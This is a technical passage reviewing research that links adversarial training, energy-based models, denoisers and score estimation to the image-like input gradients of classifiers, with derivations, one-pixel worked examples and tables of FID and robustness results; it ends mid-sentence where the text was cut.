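Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model for Understanding the Generative Ability*, argue that adversarial training is a biased form of maximum-likelihood training. They start with the attack. Leaving out the limit on its size, each attack step is

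$$\hat x\leftarrow\hat x+\alpha\big[\nabla\log p(\hat x)-\nabla f_y(\hat x)\big],$$

where $p(\hat x)$ is the implicit density. A step of Langevin dynamics is

$$\hat x\leftarrow\hat x+\alpha\nabla\log p(\hat x)+\sqrt{2\alpha}\,\epsilon,$$

with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$. Both contain the score of the implicit density, so Wang and colleagues treat attacked images as approximate samples from the model, with an extra push away from the correct class.

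The attack resembles Langevin dynamics less closely than it appears to. The logit gradient $\nabla f_y$ is the sum of the log-probability gradient and the same score, so the score cancels and the attack step is $-\alpha\nabla\log p(y\mid\hat x)$. Two classifiers with the same predicted probabilities but different implicit densities would therefore produce identical attacks, whereas Langevin dynamics would lead to different images.

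For the weight update, Wang and colleagues take the maximum-likelihood gradient and insert a pair consisting of the attacked image and the original label:

$$\nabla_\theta f_y(x)-\nabla_\theta f_{\hat y}(\hat x)=\underbrace{\nabla_\theta f_y(x)-\nabla_\theta f_y(\hat x)}_{\text{consistency}}+\underbrace{\nabla_\theta f_y(\hat x)-\nabla_\theta f_{\hat y}(\hat x)}_{\text{contrastive}} .$$

Averaging the contrastive part over the labels $\hat y$ that the classifier predicts for $\hat x$ gives $\nabla_\theta\log p(y\mid\hat x)$, which is the update in adversarial training. If we replace $\hat x$ with the real image $x$, the consistency part disappears and the ordinary training update remains. On this view, ordinary classifiers generate poor images because they never train on images from the model.

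Under this decomposition, adversarial training would be equivalent to half of maximum likelihood if attacked images were distributed like samples from the model. But every attacked image lies within $\varepsilon$ of a training image, so this can hold only for a model that already puts nearly all its probability within $\varepsilon$ of the training images. The missing half, the consistency part, also matters because it is the only part that compares two images, making the real image more probable than the sample.

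Wang and colleagues connect the consistency part to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the class probabilities at $x$ and at $\hat x$. But equal probabilities do not imply equal logits, since all the logits could shift by the same amount. TRADES also pushes the outputs at the two images together, whereas the consistency part favours the real image until the model matches the data.

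They tested the idea by generating CIFAR-10 images with the same adversarially trained ResNet-50 that Santurkar and colleagues used. Following the log-probability gradient gave an Inception Score of 9.26 and a Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) of 56.72. Following the logit gradient, which adds the score of the implicit density, gave 9.77 and 56.26, and adding that score a second time gave 9.80 and 55.91. The implicit density therefore seems to contain useful information, but using it improved the FID by less than one point.

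Zhu and colleagues also got better images by following the joint energy instead of the loss. They attributed the improvement to removing $E(x)$, which they considered poorly trained. But removing $E(x)$ from the formula adds the score of the implicit density to the gradient, so their result is also weak evidence that this score helps.

Class labels do not seem to be essential for generation. Wang and colleagues adversarially trained networks without labels to match two altered copies of the same image, and generated images by spreading them out in the network's feature space. Their best FID was 36.4, better than the classifier's. A diffusion model had a similar Inception Score but an FID of 3.17. Wang and colleagues found that their images had realistic overall structure but shared local artifacts.

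### Energies of clean and attacked images

In *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models*, Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2024) measured the joint and image energies before and after nine kinds of attack on a non-robust CIFAR-10 classifier. The usual attack on the cross-entropy loss raised the joint energy for the correct label and sharply lowered the image energy, which fell further with more attack steps. The classifier's implicit density was therefore higher for attacked images than for real ones, as Beadini and Masi (2023) had already reported in *Exploring the Connection between Robust and Generative Models*.

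This happens because a network that is very confident in a wrong label usually has a very large logit for it, and one large logit is enough to make the image energy low. Mirza and colleagues found that a targeted attack, which lowers the loss for a chosen wrong label, raised the image energy instead. Attacks on the difference between logits fooled the classifier while leaving the image energy almost unchanged. Low image energy is therefore a side effect of one kind of attack, and an image can be adversarial without it.

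One study measured the energy gap $E(x)-E(\hat x)$ between a real image and its attacked version in networks trained with eight published CIFAR-10 methods, whose robust accuracy ranged from 49% to 71%. The gaps tended to be closer to zero and less spread out in the more robust networks. These networks also differ in training data and loss, so the comparison cannot show that smaller energy gaps cause robustness.

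In standard adversarial training, the energy gap between original and attacked training images stayed small at first, but late in training the energy of the attacked images rose well above that of the originals. At the same point, the error on attacked test images began to increase, a problem known as robust overfitting. An energy model that memorised its training images would show the same pattern, because its energy would dip at each one. With TRADES, the gap stayed near zero.

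Mirza and colleagues rewrite the TRADES penalty in terms of energies and conclude that it aligns the energies of real and attacked images. The penalty contains the gap $E(x)-E(\hat x)$, but it also contains joint energies. Adding the same constant to all of one image's logits changes the gap, but the joint energies cancel that change and the penalty stays the same. The penalty alone therefore does not guarantee the small gap found in experiments.

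A follow-up paper, *Understanding Adversarial Training with Energy-based Models* (Mirza, Briglia and colleagues, 2025), studied networks trained against one-step attacks. Such networks can suddenly lose their robustness to stronger attacks, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. When this happened, the gap jumped in the opposite direction, with attacked images getting much lower energy than the originals, as in an ordinary network. Adding a term that smooths the energy around training images reduced both kinds of overfitting on several benchmarks. This is better evidence that the energy matters for robustness than the correlation across published networks, because the researchers changed the energy deliberately.

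A flat energy does not predict how well a network generates images. In the 2024 experiments, the most robust network trained with an $\ell_\infty$ limit had a worse FID than a much less robust standard one (97.38 versus 72.15). With an $\ell_2$ limit, the most robust network had the better FID (30.74 versus 45.19).

The starting point had a much larger effect. When sampling started from random noise, the most robust $\ell_\infty$ network produced saturated colours without recognisable objects, and its FID was 357.21. The FID fell to 64.98 when sampling started from a Gaussian fitted to the images of each class. With an accurate density, Langevin samples eventually stop depending on the starting point, although this may take more steps than anyone can run. The result suggests that this network's energy leads to realistic images only from starting points that already resemble them, as expected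 if adversarial training shapes the energy only near the data.

### Adding an explicit density term

In early hybrids, adding a density term to adversarial training substantially lowered FID, which suggests that adversarial training alone does not fit the density well. On CIFAR-10, *Adversarial Training Improves Joint Energy-Based Generative Modelling* (Korst and Asadulaev, 2022) reports an FID of 85.12 for a robust classifier, 48.25 for a joint energy-based model and 41.17 for a combination of the two.

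Zhu and colleagues' own hybrid scored 38.24, compared with 60.90 for adversarial training and 38.40 for a joint energy-based model trained without attacks. Adding attacks to the joint model's training therefore had almost no effect on its images, but it raised accuracy under attack from 6% to 31% and lowered accuracy on clean images from 93% to 85%.

In *Your Classifier Can Do More*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the energies of real, attacked and generated images. The average energy difference between a real image and its attacked version was 10.18 for an ordinary network, 5.93 for a joint energy-based model and 1.46 after adversarial training. But the joint models gave real and generated images more similar energies than adversarial training did. Jiang and colleagues therefore combined the cross-entropy on attacked images with the usual density term and a term meant to keep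 the energies of real and attacked images close.

Their best CIFAR-10 network classified 90.39% of clean images correctly and 66.30% under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Its generated images had an FID of 27.42 and an Inception Score of 8.05. The energy terms explain only part of the network's robustness. In a version of the method built on a different joint energy-based model, the cross-entropy term alone gave 62.96% under AutoAttack, well above the 55.52% of the best competing adversarial training method they tested without extra data.

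The energy terms mattered much more for generation. In the same version, adding the term that links real and attacked images lowered the FID from 173.53 to 42.57, and adding the density term as well lowered it only slightly further, to 39.67. The linking term compares the energies of two images, which adversarial training does not do, so it limits how freely the network can shift all its logits together. However, the network trained with only the cross-entropy term also broke down after 41 epochs, so its FID of 173.53 may exaggerate the improvement.

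The strongest evidence comes from *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They continue training an adversarially trained network with an extra term. For this term, they take photographs from outside the dataset, change them step by step to lower their image energy, and train the network to tell the results from real images by their energy. This raises the energy of inputs that adversarial training never reaches. In the table, robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack with an $\ell_2$ limit, and the ImageNet network is a ResNet-50.

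| Dataset | Training | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | Inception Score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 92.43% | 75.73% | 9.58 | 28.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | With extra term | 91.92% | 75.75% | 9.92 | 9.12 |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | 72.16% | 47.78% | 9.54 | 23.59 |
| CIFAR-100 | With extra term | 65.76% | 45.94% | 10.99 | 10.73 |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 64.91% | 39.96% | 286.2 | 15.12 |
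| ImageNet | With extra term | 61.31% | 39.96% | 322.65 | 6.87 |

The FID fell by more than half on every dataset, so adversarial training alone had only partly fitted the distribution of images. Robust accuracy hardly changed on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Two networks can therefore be almost equally robust even when one's energy guides image generation much better than the other's.

The outside photographs alone don't explain the improvement. An earlier method, RATIO, uses the same photographs for CIFAR-10 but trains the network to give low-confidence predictions on them, even under attack. Its FID was 21.96, much closer to that of plain adversarial training.

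Generation also started from outside photographs, so the scores for adversarial training alone look better than they would if it had started from noise. After adversarial training, a wider ImageNet network was more accurate and more robust than the ResNet-50, but its FID was 37.33. The most accurate of the adversarially trained networks had an FID of 44.46 with zero generation steps, which is apparently the score of the starting photographs. With the extra term, it reached an FID of 3.29 after 36 steps, better than some well-known diffusion models.

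The extra term improves generation, but it does not make the network learn the full density. Yin and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and capacity and a search that always finds the lowest energy, the best solution gives every real image the same energy. The model can then distinguish possible images from impossible ones, but its energy does not reflect how common each image is. In *Learning Energy-Based Models With Adversarial Training*, Yin, Li and Rohde (2022) had found the same for a version without classes. The ideal logits on real images are $\log p(y\mid x)$, as in the ideal solution under gradient-norm regularization. In practice the search is short and does not find the lowest energy, so trained networks may depart from this solution. Even so, good generated images do not show that the logit gradient matches the class-conditional score, because gradients that lead back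 to the set of real images, and towards the right class within it, could be enough to produce them.

Improving a model's image generation eventually makes it a worse classifier. When Yin and colleagues doubled the number of search steps on ImageNet from 15 to 30, FID improved from 6.87 to 5.28, but accuracy fell by 5.4 percentage points and robust accuracy by 2.8.

The extra term seems to help near real images too. Yin and colleagues changed training images until the network confidently assigned them to another class, then compared the results with real images of that class. At a confidence of about 0.89, their perturbations were half as large as RATIO's, and the changed images had an FID of 25.53, compared with 43.18 for RATIO. These perturbations are still large enough to change what the picture shows, so testing the gradient at the original image requires an estimate of the true score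 there.

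## From Gaussian noise to denoisers and scores

Nobody knows the true score of natural images, but a network can learn the score of images with added Gaussian noise. On these noisy images, the gradient of an ideal classifier has an exact relation to the score. The energy-based interpretation of ordinary logits does not provide such an exact relation.

### The score of noisy images

Take a clean image $x$ and add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value, giving a noisy image $\tilde x$. The density of noisy images is the clean distribution blurred by the noise:

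$$p_\sigma(\tilde x)=\int p(x)\,\mathcal N(\tilde x;\,x,\sigma^2I)\,dx .$$

This density is smooth and positive everywhere, even if the clean images lie on a thin surface. Differentiating the Gaussian with respect to $\tilde x$ multiplies it by $(x-\tilde x)/\sigma^2$, so

$$\nabla p_\sigma(\tilde x)=\frac1{\sigma^2}\int (x-\tilde x)\,p(x)\,\mathcal N(\tilde x;\,x,\sigma^2I)\,dx .$$

Dividing by $p_\sigma(\tilde x)$ turns the integral into an average over the clean images that could have produced $\tilde x$, each weighted by its probability:

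$$\nabla\log p_\sigma(\tilde x)=\frac{\mathbb E[x\mid\tilde x]-\tilde x}{\sigma^2}.$$

Statisticians call this Tweedie's formula, and *Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with Iterative Source Error Correction* (2023) credits it to a 1961 paper by Miyasawa. The average $\mathbb E[x\mid\tilde x]$ is the guess at the clean image with the smallest mean squared error, so it is the output of an ideal denoiser, which we can write as $D(\tilde x)$. The score therefore points from the noisy image towards its best reconstruction. The same calculation with images of class $y$ only gives the class-conditional score,

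$$\nabla\log p_\sigma(\tilde x\mid y)=\frac{D_y(\tilde x)-\tilde x}{\sigma^2},$$

where $D_y$ is the ideal denoiser for someone who knows the class.

In 2011 Vincent showed how to learn the score from this relation. A network takes only $\tilde x$ as input and is trained to predict $(x-\tilde x)/\sigma^2$, which can be computed during training because the clean image $x$ is known. Under a squared-error loss, the best prediction is the average of the target given $\tilde x$, and by Tweedie's formula that average is the score. In *PurSAMERE*, Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026) use a network trained this way to move attacked images towards more probable ones before classifying them. They warn that errors in a learned score can make it zero where the density has no peak.

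### The ideal classifier's gradient is a difference of denoisers

The Bayes-optimal classifier for noisy images outputs $p_\sigma(y\mid\tilde x)$. By Bayes' rule, its log-probability gradient is the class-conditional score minus the score of all noisy images. The term $-\tilde x$ appears in both and cancels:

$$\nabla\log p_\sigma(y\mid\tilde x)=\frac{D_y(\tilde x)-D(\tilde x)}{\sigma^2}.$$

For example, suppose each picture has one pixel, whose clean value is $1$ in one class and $-1$ in the other. The classes are equally common, and $\sigma=1$. At $\tilde x=0.5$, the denoiser for the first class returns 1. The general denoiser returns the average of $1$ and $-1$, weighted by their probabilities, 0.731 and 0.269, which is 0.462. The gradient is therefore $(1-0.462)/1=0.538$. Differentiating the classifier directly gives the same value. The probability of the first class is the logistic function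 $1/(1+e^{-2\tilde x})$, and the derivative of its logarithm is $2(1-0.731)=0.538$.

This gives a concrete reason for a gradient to look like an image, because it is the difference between two averages of clean images. The general denoiser is itself an average of the class denoisers, weighted by the class probabilities. With two classes, the gradient therefore equals

$$\big(1-p_\sigma(y\mid\tilde x)\big)\,\frac{D_y(\tilde x)-D_{\text{other}}(\tilde x)}{\sigma^2}.$$

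Anything the two reconstructions have in common disappears, and the whole gradient fades as the classifier becomes certain of class $y$.

The formula also implies off-manifold robustness in some cases. If all clean images lie in a flat subspace, so do their averages, and the gradient has no normal component at any noise level. On a curved manifold, averages fall slightly off the surface, but the gradient still runs nearly along it if the noise is small and both classes have images close to $\tilde x$. If the classes occupy parallel lines, the difference between the two reconstructions points straight from one line to the other, so even the ideal gradient is normal to the data.

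The class-conditional score can be mostly normal to the data, unlike the log-probability gradient. If the two classes are at $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, again with $\sigma=1$, and the noisy input is $(0.5,0.8)$, the score for the first class is $(0.5,-0.8)$. This is mostly normal because it points in the direction that removes the noise. The log-probability gradient is $(0.538,0)$, which has no normal component. Most of the noise in a real picture is normal to the manifold, so a logit gradient equal to the class-conditional score would also be mostly normal at noisy inputs. But cross-entropy training on noisy images does not produce such a logit gradient, because adding the same function to all the logits leaves the loss unchanged.

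The ideal classifier's sensitivity is also limited. Two averages of clean images cannot be further apart than the two most distant clean images, so the gradient's length is at most that distance divided by $\sigma^2$. Doubling $\sigma$ cuts this limit to a quarter.

### Randomized smoothing adds noise twice

Kaur and colleagues trained their base network on noisy images with the cross-entropy loss, which is lowest for the Bayes-optimal classifier on noisy images. Training therefore pushes the network toward a classifier whose log-probability gradient is a difference of denoisers. This could explain why they found image-like gradients without adversarial training.

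Averaging the outputs over noise at test time smooths the classifier a second time. In the one-pixel example, the ideal classifier gives the first class a probability of 0.731 at 0.5. Averaging its probabilities over fresh noise of the same strength lowers this to 0.648. The result is not the ideal classifier for twice the noise variance, which would give 0.622. The gradient changes too, and by an amount that depends on what we average:

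| Quantity differentiated at 0.5 | Gradient |
|---|---|
| Log-probability, no averaging | 0.538 |
| Logarithm of the averaged probability | 0.434 |
| Averaged log-probability | 0.705 |

Only the first of these equals the difference of denoisers at 0.5. The last is an average of such differences over many noisy copies of the input, so it should still look like an image.

The second round of noise may still be useful. Noise with $\sigma=0.25$ moves each training image by a distance of about 97, so a clean photograph is an unusual input for the base network. The formula holds for an ideal classifier even on clean images, but a trained one has had little training on them. Adding noise at test time makes the inputs resemble the training images again, and averaging over many noise draws removes most of the dependence on any one draw.

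The formula does not fully cover the main experiments of Kaur and colleagues, because they followed the gradient of the average logit, which includes the gradient of any function the network adds to all its logits. This extra term may have helped, since the logit gave more convincing pictures than the cross-entropy loss. A simpler explanation may be that the gradient of the loss shrank once the network was confident of the target class.

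### Stein's identity and SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad needs a separate explanation, since it also works on networks that never saw noise in training. Write the smoothed version of any output $f$ as an integral over the noisy inputs $u=x+\epsilon$:

$$\hat f_\sigma(x)=\int f(u)\,\mathcal N(u;\,x,\sigma^2I)\,du .$$

Only the Gaussian depends on $x$, and differentiating it with respect to $x$ multiplies it by $(u-x)/\sigma^2=\epsilon/\sigma^2$. Integration by parts then moves the derivative onto $f$:

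$$\nabla\hat f_\sigma(x)=\frac1{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb E\big[\epsilon\,f(x+\epsilon)\big]=\mathbb E\big[\nabla f(x+\epsilon)\big].$$

The second equality is Stein's identity. It holds if $f$ has no jumps and does not grow too fast, even if $f$ has kinks, as ReLU networks do. SmoothGrad averages $\nabla f(x+\epsilon)$ over several noise draws, so it gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the smoothed output. The random error shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of draws, so with 50 draws it is about one seventh of the error with a single draw.

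The middle expression uses only the outputs of $f$, so it works even if $f$ has no useful gradient. Kaur and colleagues describe a "hard" form of randomized smoothing, in which the base classifier returns only a class label. Suppose it returns 1 when a single pixel is above zero and 0 otherwise. Its own gradient is zero almost everywhere, but with $\sigma=1$ the smoothed output has a slope of 0.352 at $x=0.5$. However, estimates from the middle expression have a large random error. If $f$ always equals 1, the true gradient is zero, yet one draw with $\sigma=0.25$ on a 224 by 224 colour image gives a gradient estimate of length about 1,550. Averaging the gradients of $f$ avoids this error, because each gradient is zero in that case.

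The middle expression is also the slope of the best linear fit to $f$ over the noisy inputs, so a SmoothGrad map shows the broad trend of the output around an image and suppresses fine fluctuations. Gaussian averaging multiplies a ripple $\sin(kx)$ by $e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}$, so a ripple with a wavelength of $10\sigma$ keeps 82% of its amplitude, while one with a wavelength of $\sigma$ keeps less than a hundred-millionth.

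But the identity holds for every such function, including networks that give meaningless answers on noisy images, so it cannot explain why the broad trend looks like part of an object. The trend comes from differences of denoisers in a network trained on noise, but not in an ordinary network. *Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization* (2025) notes that off-the-shelf classifiers are typically not robust to Gaussian noise. Averaging their gradients over strong noise therefore mixes in gradients from inputs that they misclassify. That would fit Smilkov and colleagues' findings that moderate noise gave the clearest maps and that adding noise during training made them clearer still.

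### Weak noise acts as a gradient penalty

In 1995 Bishop showed that training with weak noise is equivalent to adding a penalty on derivatives. For the cross-entropy loss, we can derive this from a Taylor expansion. The first-order term averages to zero over the noise, which leaves

$$\mathbb E_\epsilon\big[L(x+\epsilon)\big]\approx L(x)+\tfrac12\sigma^2\operatorname{tr}\nabla^2L(x).$$

Now suppose that the classifier's probabilities match how often each label occurs at $x$. The probabilities always sum to 1, so their second derivatives sum to zero, and averaging over the labels gives

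$$\mathbb E_y\big[\operatorname{tr}\nabla^2L\big]=\mathbb E_y\big[\|\nabla_xL\|^2\big].$$

Noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ thus has the same effect as gradient-norm regularization of the loss with $\lambda=\sigma^2/2$. In the one-pixel example at 0.5, the squared loss gradient averages $0.731\cdot0.538^2+0.269\cdot1.462^2=0.786$. Noise with $\sigma=0.1$ should add 0.004 to the expected loss of 0.582.

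The trade-off argument for the normal component therefore also applies to training with weak noise. A similar connection holds for autoencoders, which are networks that compress and rebuild their input. *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution* (2012) links those trained to remove noise with those trained under a derivative penalty, and shows that the penalised ones estimate the score.

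The approximation gets worse as $\sigma$ grows, and it fails for an overconfident classifier, whose probabilities do not match the labels. The difference-of-denoisers formula does not require a small $\sigma$, but it describes only a perfectly trained classifier.

### What does not carry over to worst-case perturbations

Random noise almost never points along the gradient. If an output is linear with gradient $w$, noise changes it by about $\sigma\|w\|$. A worst-case perturbation as long as the typical noise vector, $\sigma\sqrt d$, changes it by $\sigma\sqrt d\,\|w\|$. For a 224 by 224 colour image, the worst-case change is about 388 times as large. Noise of length 97 therefore changes a linear classifier's output about as much as an adversarial perturbation of length 0.25.

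Adversarial attacks and weak noise also penalize the gradient differently. An attack of length $\varepsilon$ always raises the loss, so the first-order term does not average out and the penalty is $\varepsilon\|\nabla_xL\|$. With weak noise, that term averages out, leaving only a penalty on the gradient's squared length. Both penalties shorten the gradient, but the squared penalty is weaker on gradients that are already short.

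For larger perturbations, the connection to denoisers no longer holds. Gaussian noise is independent of the label and the classifier, so the noisy images of each class have a fixed density and score. An attack depends on both, so the distribution of attacked images changes whenever the classifier does, and Tweedie's formula has no fixed density to apply to.

In the one-pixel example, suppose an attacker can move each picture by up to 0.5. Any classifier that is confident and correct within 0.5 of both $1$ and $-1$ has an adversarial loss near zero, whatever its gradient is at 0.2. Training with Gaussian noise, however, has a single best set of class probabilities, which fixes the log-probability gradient everywhere. Denoisers can therefore explain the gradients of classifiers trained this way, but the explanation extends to adversarially trained networks only by analogy.

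### Low loss with a wrong gradient

Even with Gaussian noise, the exact result is about an ideal classifier. As the sine-wave example showed, a trained classifier can have nearly the same cross-entropy as the ideal one but a very different gradient. *Denoising Likelihood Score Matching for Conditional Score-based Data Generation* (Chao, Sun and colleagues, 2022) found that this also happens in ordinary training, where no artificial ripple is added.

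They trained a classifier on noisy points from two interlocking crescents in the plane, where they could compute the true gradient. With the cross-entropy loss, the classifier's log-probability gradient differed from the true one by an average distance of 0.190 for one class and 0.181 for the other. During training, the cross-entropy fell while the gradient error rose. They averaged the error evenly over a region of the plane, so some of it comes from places with few training points, where the loss has little influence. Image generation and large attacks can also pass through such places.

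*Classification Diffusion Models* (Yadin, Elata and Michaeli, 2024) deals with the problem in a classifier that estimates how much noise an image contains. One of its classes is pure Gaussian noise, whose score is known to be $-x$ for unit variance. The full score for any other noise level is the gradient of that level's log-probability, minus the gradient for pure noise, plus the known score. This gives a complete denoiser instead of a difference between two. Training with cross-entropy alone gave poor results because the network's probabilities were accurate for noise levels close to the correct one but not for distant ones, and the formula uses the probability of pure noise even when the image is almost clean.

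A classifier's gradient can also point in the right direction but have the wrong length. Multiplying the logits of the ideal one-pixel classifier by 10 leaves all its decisions unchanged. But at a pixel value of 0.5, its probability for the first class rises from 0.731 to 0.99995, and its log-probability gradient shrinks from 0.538 to 0.0009. *Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization* describes this failure in diffusion models that use a classifier's gradient to steer generation towards a class. An off-the-shelf classifier assigns a probability near 1 too early, so its gradient vanishes and the remaining steps get almost no guidance. According to *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (2025), the standard method requires a classifier trained on the same noise as the diffusion model, as the difference-of-denoisers formula would suggest.

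The guarantee that Sahu and colleagues prove for smooth classifiers applies to this setting. Written out in full, their bound on the mean squared gradient error also depends on the noise level and on the frequency $p(y)$ of the class:

$$\frac{d\,\varepsilon}{\sigma^2\,p(y)},$$

up to constant and logarithmic factors, where $\varepsilon^2$ is again the excess cross-entropy. The guarantee is therefore weaker for rare classes, and it becomes useless as the noise goes to zero, which is the case of most interest for gradients at clean photographs.

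They also fitted a model with two Gaussian classes to between 200 and 5,000 samples in 50 dimensions. More data reduced both the excess cross-entropy and the gradient error, so the two can fall together. This case was favourable because the fitted model had the same form as the true distribution and was smooth by construction, so the result gives little reason to expect the same of a deep network.

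### Training the gradient directly

Chao and colleagues corrected the gradient by adding a denoising task to the classifier's training. They first train a separate network $s(\tilde x)$ to estimate the score of all noisy images, and then train the classifier to reduce

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\,\Big\|\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid\tilde x)+s(\tilde x)-\frac{x-\tilde x}{\sigma^2}\Big\|^2 .$$

Averaging the last fraction over the clean images of class $y$ that could have produced $\tilde x$ gives the class-conditional score. If $s$ is accurate, the best classifier gradient is the difference between the two scores, and hence between the two denoisers. Training with this loss alone was unstable on real images, so the experiments combined it with cross-entropy.

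On the crescents, this reduced the gradient error to 0.052 for both classes. When the classifier was used to guide image generation, FID improved from 4.10 to 2.25 on CIFAR-10 and from 4.52 to 3.86 on CIFAR-100.

They compared this with a common trick, multiplying the classifier's gradient by a constant. On the crescents, scaling made the gradient error about 14 times as large. On CIFAR-10, it worsened the FID to 12.48 because the images became less varied. But it also raised a measure of how closely generated images resemble real ones of their class from 0.51 to 0.70, while the denoising loss reached 0.56. A gradient that is much too large can therefore produce more typical members of a class than an accurate one.

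Yadin and colleagues solved their problem in a similar way, by adding to the training loss the squared error of the denoiser computed from the classifier's gradient. Their model then generated CIFAR-10 images and faces, whereas earlier methods based on classifying data against a reference distribution had generated nothing more complex than handwritten digits. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained classifier gradients towards targets from a diffusion model to test whether this makes the classifier robust.

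*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* combines a denoising target with adversarial training. It aims to improve flow models, which generate images by gradually transforming random noise. Because a learned flow is imperfect, its images differ slightly from real ones. The method runs real images backwards through the flow and records the result at each step. A classifier then learns to distinguish these samples from the ones that occur during generation, and its gradient moves the generated samples towards the recorded ones.

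The classifier's loss combines cross-entropy on recorded and generated samples, cross-entropy on adversarially perturbed samples, and an alignment term. For the alignment term, training adds a little Gaussian noise to a recorded sample and rewards an input gradient that points in the opposite direction to the noise. By Tweedie's formula, the average step from a noisy sample back to the clean one is proportional to the score of the noisy recorded samples. The alignment term therefore pulls the gradient towards that score alone, while the gradient of a Bayes-optimal classifier would also depend on the score of the generated samples.

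The table gives the FID on CIFAR-10 for two flow models, which differ in how noise is paired with images during training. The score network was trained only by denoising.

| Correction | First flow | Second flow |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.34 | 4.29 |
| Classifier, one step | 3.57 | 3.77 |
| Classifier, five steps | 3.47 | 3.62 |
| Score network, one step | 3.45 | 3.47 |
| Score network, eleven steps | 3.37 | 3.38 |

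Both added terms mattered. Without adversarial training, the gradients were unstable and further correction steps helped only erratically. Adversarial training alone was not enough to give this classifier a useful gradient, because without the alignment term the gradients were small and further steps did not help. Even with both terms, one step with the score network did at least as well as five with the classifier, and each classifier step required twice as many network evaluations.

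## Which part of the image an ideal classifier's gradient shows

On noisy images, the gradient of an ideal classifier's log-probability is a difference between two reconstructions, so it should leave out whatever the classes have in common. Srinivas and colleagues state a related theorem, that the input gradient of a Bayes-optimal classifier lies on the "signal manifold". The theorem covers both which pixels the gradient highlights and whether it runs along the data manifold, but each part needs conditions that the theorem leaves out.

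### Masks and the theorem

Suppose the task is to tell cats from dogs, and the backgrounds have nothing to do with the animal. For each image $x$, Srinivas and colleagues introduce a binary mask $m(x)$ with a 1 for every pixel to keep and a 0 for every pixel to drop. The kept part, $x\odot m$, is the signal, and the rest, $x\odot(1-m)$, is the distractor, where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The distractor must have the same distribution in every class:

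$$p\big(x\odot(1-m)\mid y\big)=p\big(x\odot(1-m)\big).$$

A mask that keeps every pixel always meets this condition, so the definition specifies the mask that meets it while keeping the fewest pixels on average. For images of cats and dogs, that mask should keep the pixels that show the animal.

The proof starts from Bayes' rule, which gives

$$\nabla\log p(y\mid x)=\nabla\log p(x\mid y)-\sum_j p(j\mid x)\,\nabla\log p(x\mid j).$$

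Srinivas and colleagues argue that every class-conditional score on the right is tangent to the data manifold "by definition", because the densities themselves define the manifold. A weighted sum of tangent vectors is tangent too, so the gradient on the left runs along the manifold. They then split each score into its signal pixels and its distractor pixels. Since the distractor does not depend on the label, they give its part of the score the same value $d(x)$ in every class. The probabilities sum to 1, so the distractor part of the gradient is

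$$d(x)-\sum_j p(j\mid x)\,d(x)=0.$$

They also hypothesise that gradients are perceptually aligned if and only if they lie on the signal manifold. If so, a robust classifier would have image-like gradients to the extent that it resembles the ideal classifier.

Srinivas and colleagues name two kinds of task in which the split is trivial because everything counts as signal. In ordinary MNIST, the whole digit helps to predict the label and the background is zero. In a task with many diverse classes, the background is usually correlated with the class. If a dataset mixes nature photographs with pictures of deep space, no mask can leave a background independent of the label. ImageNet probably belongs to this second group, in which case the theorem would show only that the gradient runs along the data manifold. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that defining the split by subspaces instead of pixels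 might avoid the problem.

### Distractors that an ideal classifier uses

The cancellation of $d(x)$ requires more than a distractor that is independent of the label. Write $x_s$ for the signal pixels and $x_d$ for the distractor pixels. Then

$$\log p(x\mid y)=\log p(x_d)+\log p(x_s\mid x_d,y).$$

The first term is the same for every class, but the second can also change with $x_d$, by different amounts in different classes. The cancellation is guaranteed if signal and distractor are independent within each class.

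The earlier linear example, in which subtracting $x_2$ from $x_1$ removes noise, is therefore a counterexample to the theorem, because the mask drops $x_2$ but the ideal classifier uses it. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, work out the general Gaussian case. The label is $\pm1$, the first input is the label plus noise of standard deviation $s_1$, and the second is pure noise of standard deviation $s_2$. If the two noises have correlation $c$, the Bayes-optimal weights are proportional to

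$$\big(1,\;-c\,s_1/s_2\big).$$

With variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, this is about $(1,-1.01)$, so the gradient gives the uninformative input about as much weight as the informative one. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), many popular attribution methods assign importance to such inputs.

The same thing can happen in photographs. Suppose a classifier has to tell white cats from grey ones. A grey cat in strong light can be as bright as a white cat in weak light, so an ideal classifier would use the brightness of the wall behind the cat to estimate how strong the light is. Its gradient would therefore highlight the wall, even though the wall's brightness is independent of the cat's colour.

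For linear models, Wilming and colleagues also consider the remedy of multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the inputs. In their example, this gives the second input a value of exactly zero. The product shows which inputs contain the signal, whereas the weights describe how to extract it.

### Scores that point back to the manifold

The claim that class-conditional scores are tangent to the manifold is also doubtful. Srinivas and colleagues add noise to the data so that the ideal classifier is defined off the manifold. This noise gives the scores a component normal to the manifold, as in the earlier example with classes at two points. When the noise is weak, the normal component can be much larger than the tangent one.

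Suppose two equally common classes lie on the $x_1$ axis, with means $1$ and $-1$ and variance 1, and add Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.1$ in both directions. The variance becomes 1.01 along the axis and 0.01 across it. At the point $(0.5,0.1)$, which is a typical distance from the axis, the scores of the two classes are

$$\Big(\frac{1-0.5}{1.01},\,-\frac{0.1}{0.01}\Big)\approx(0.50,\,-10),\qquad \Big(\frac{-1-0.5}{1.01},\,-\frac{0.1}{0.01}\Big)\approx(-1.49,\,-10).$$

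Normal directions account for 99.8% of the squared length of the first score. The probability of the first class is 0.729, and its log-probability gradient is

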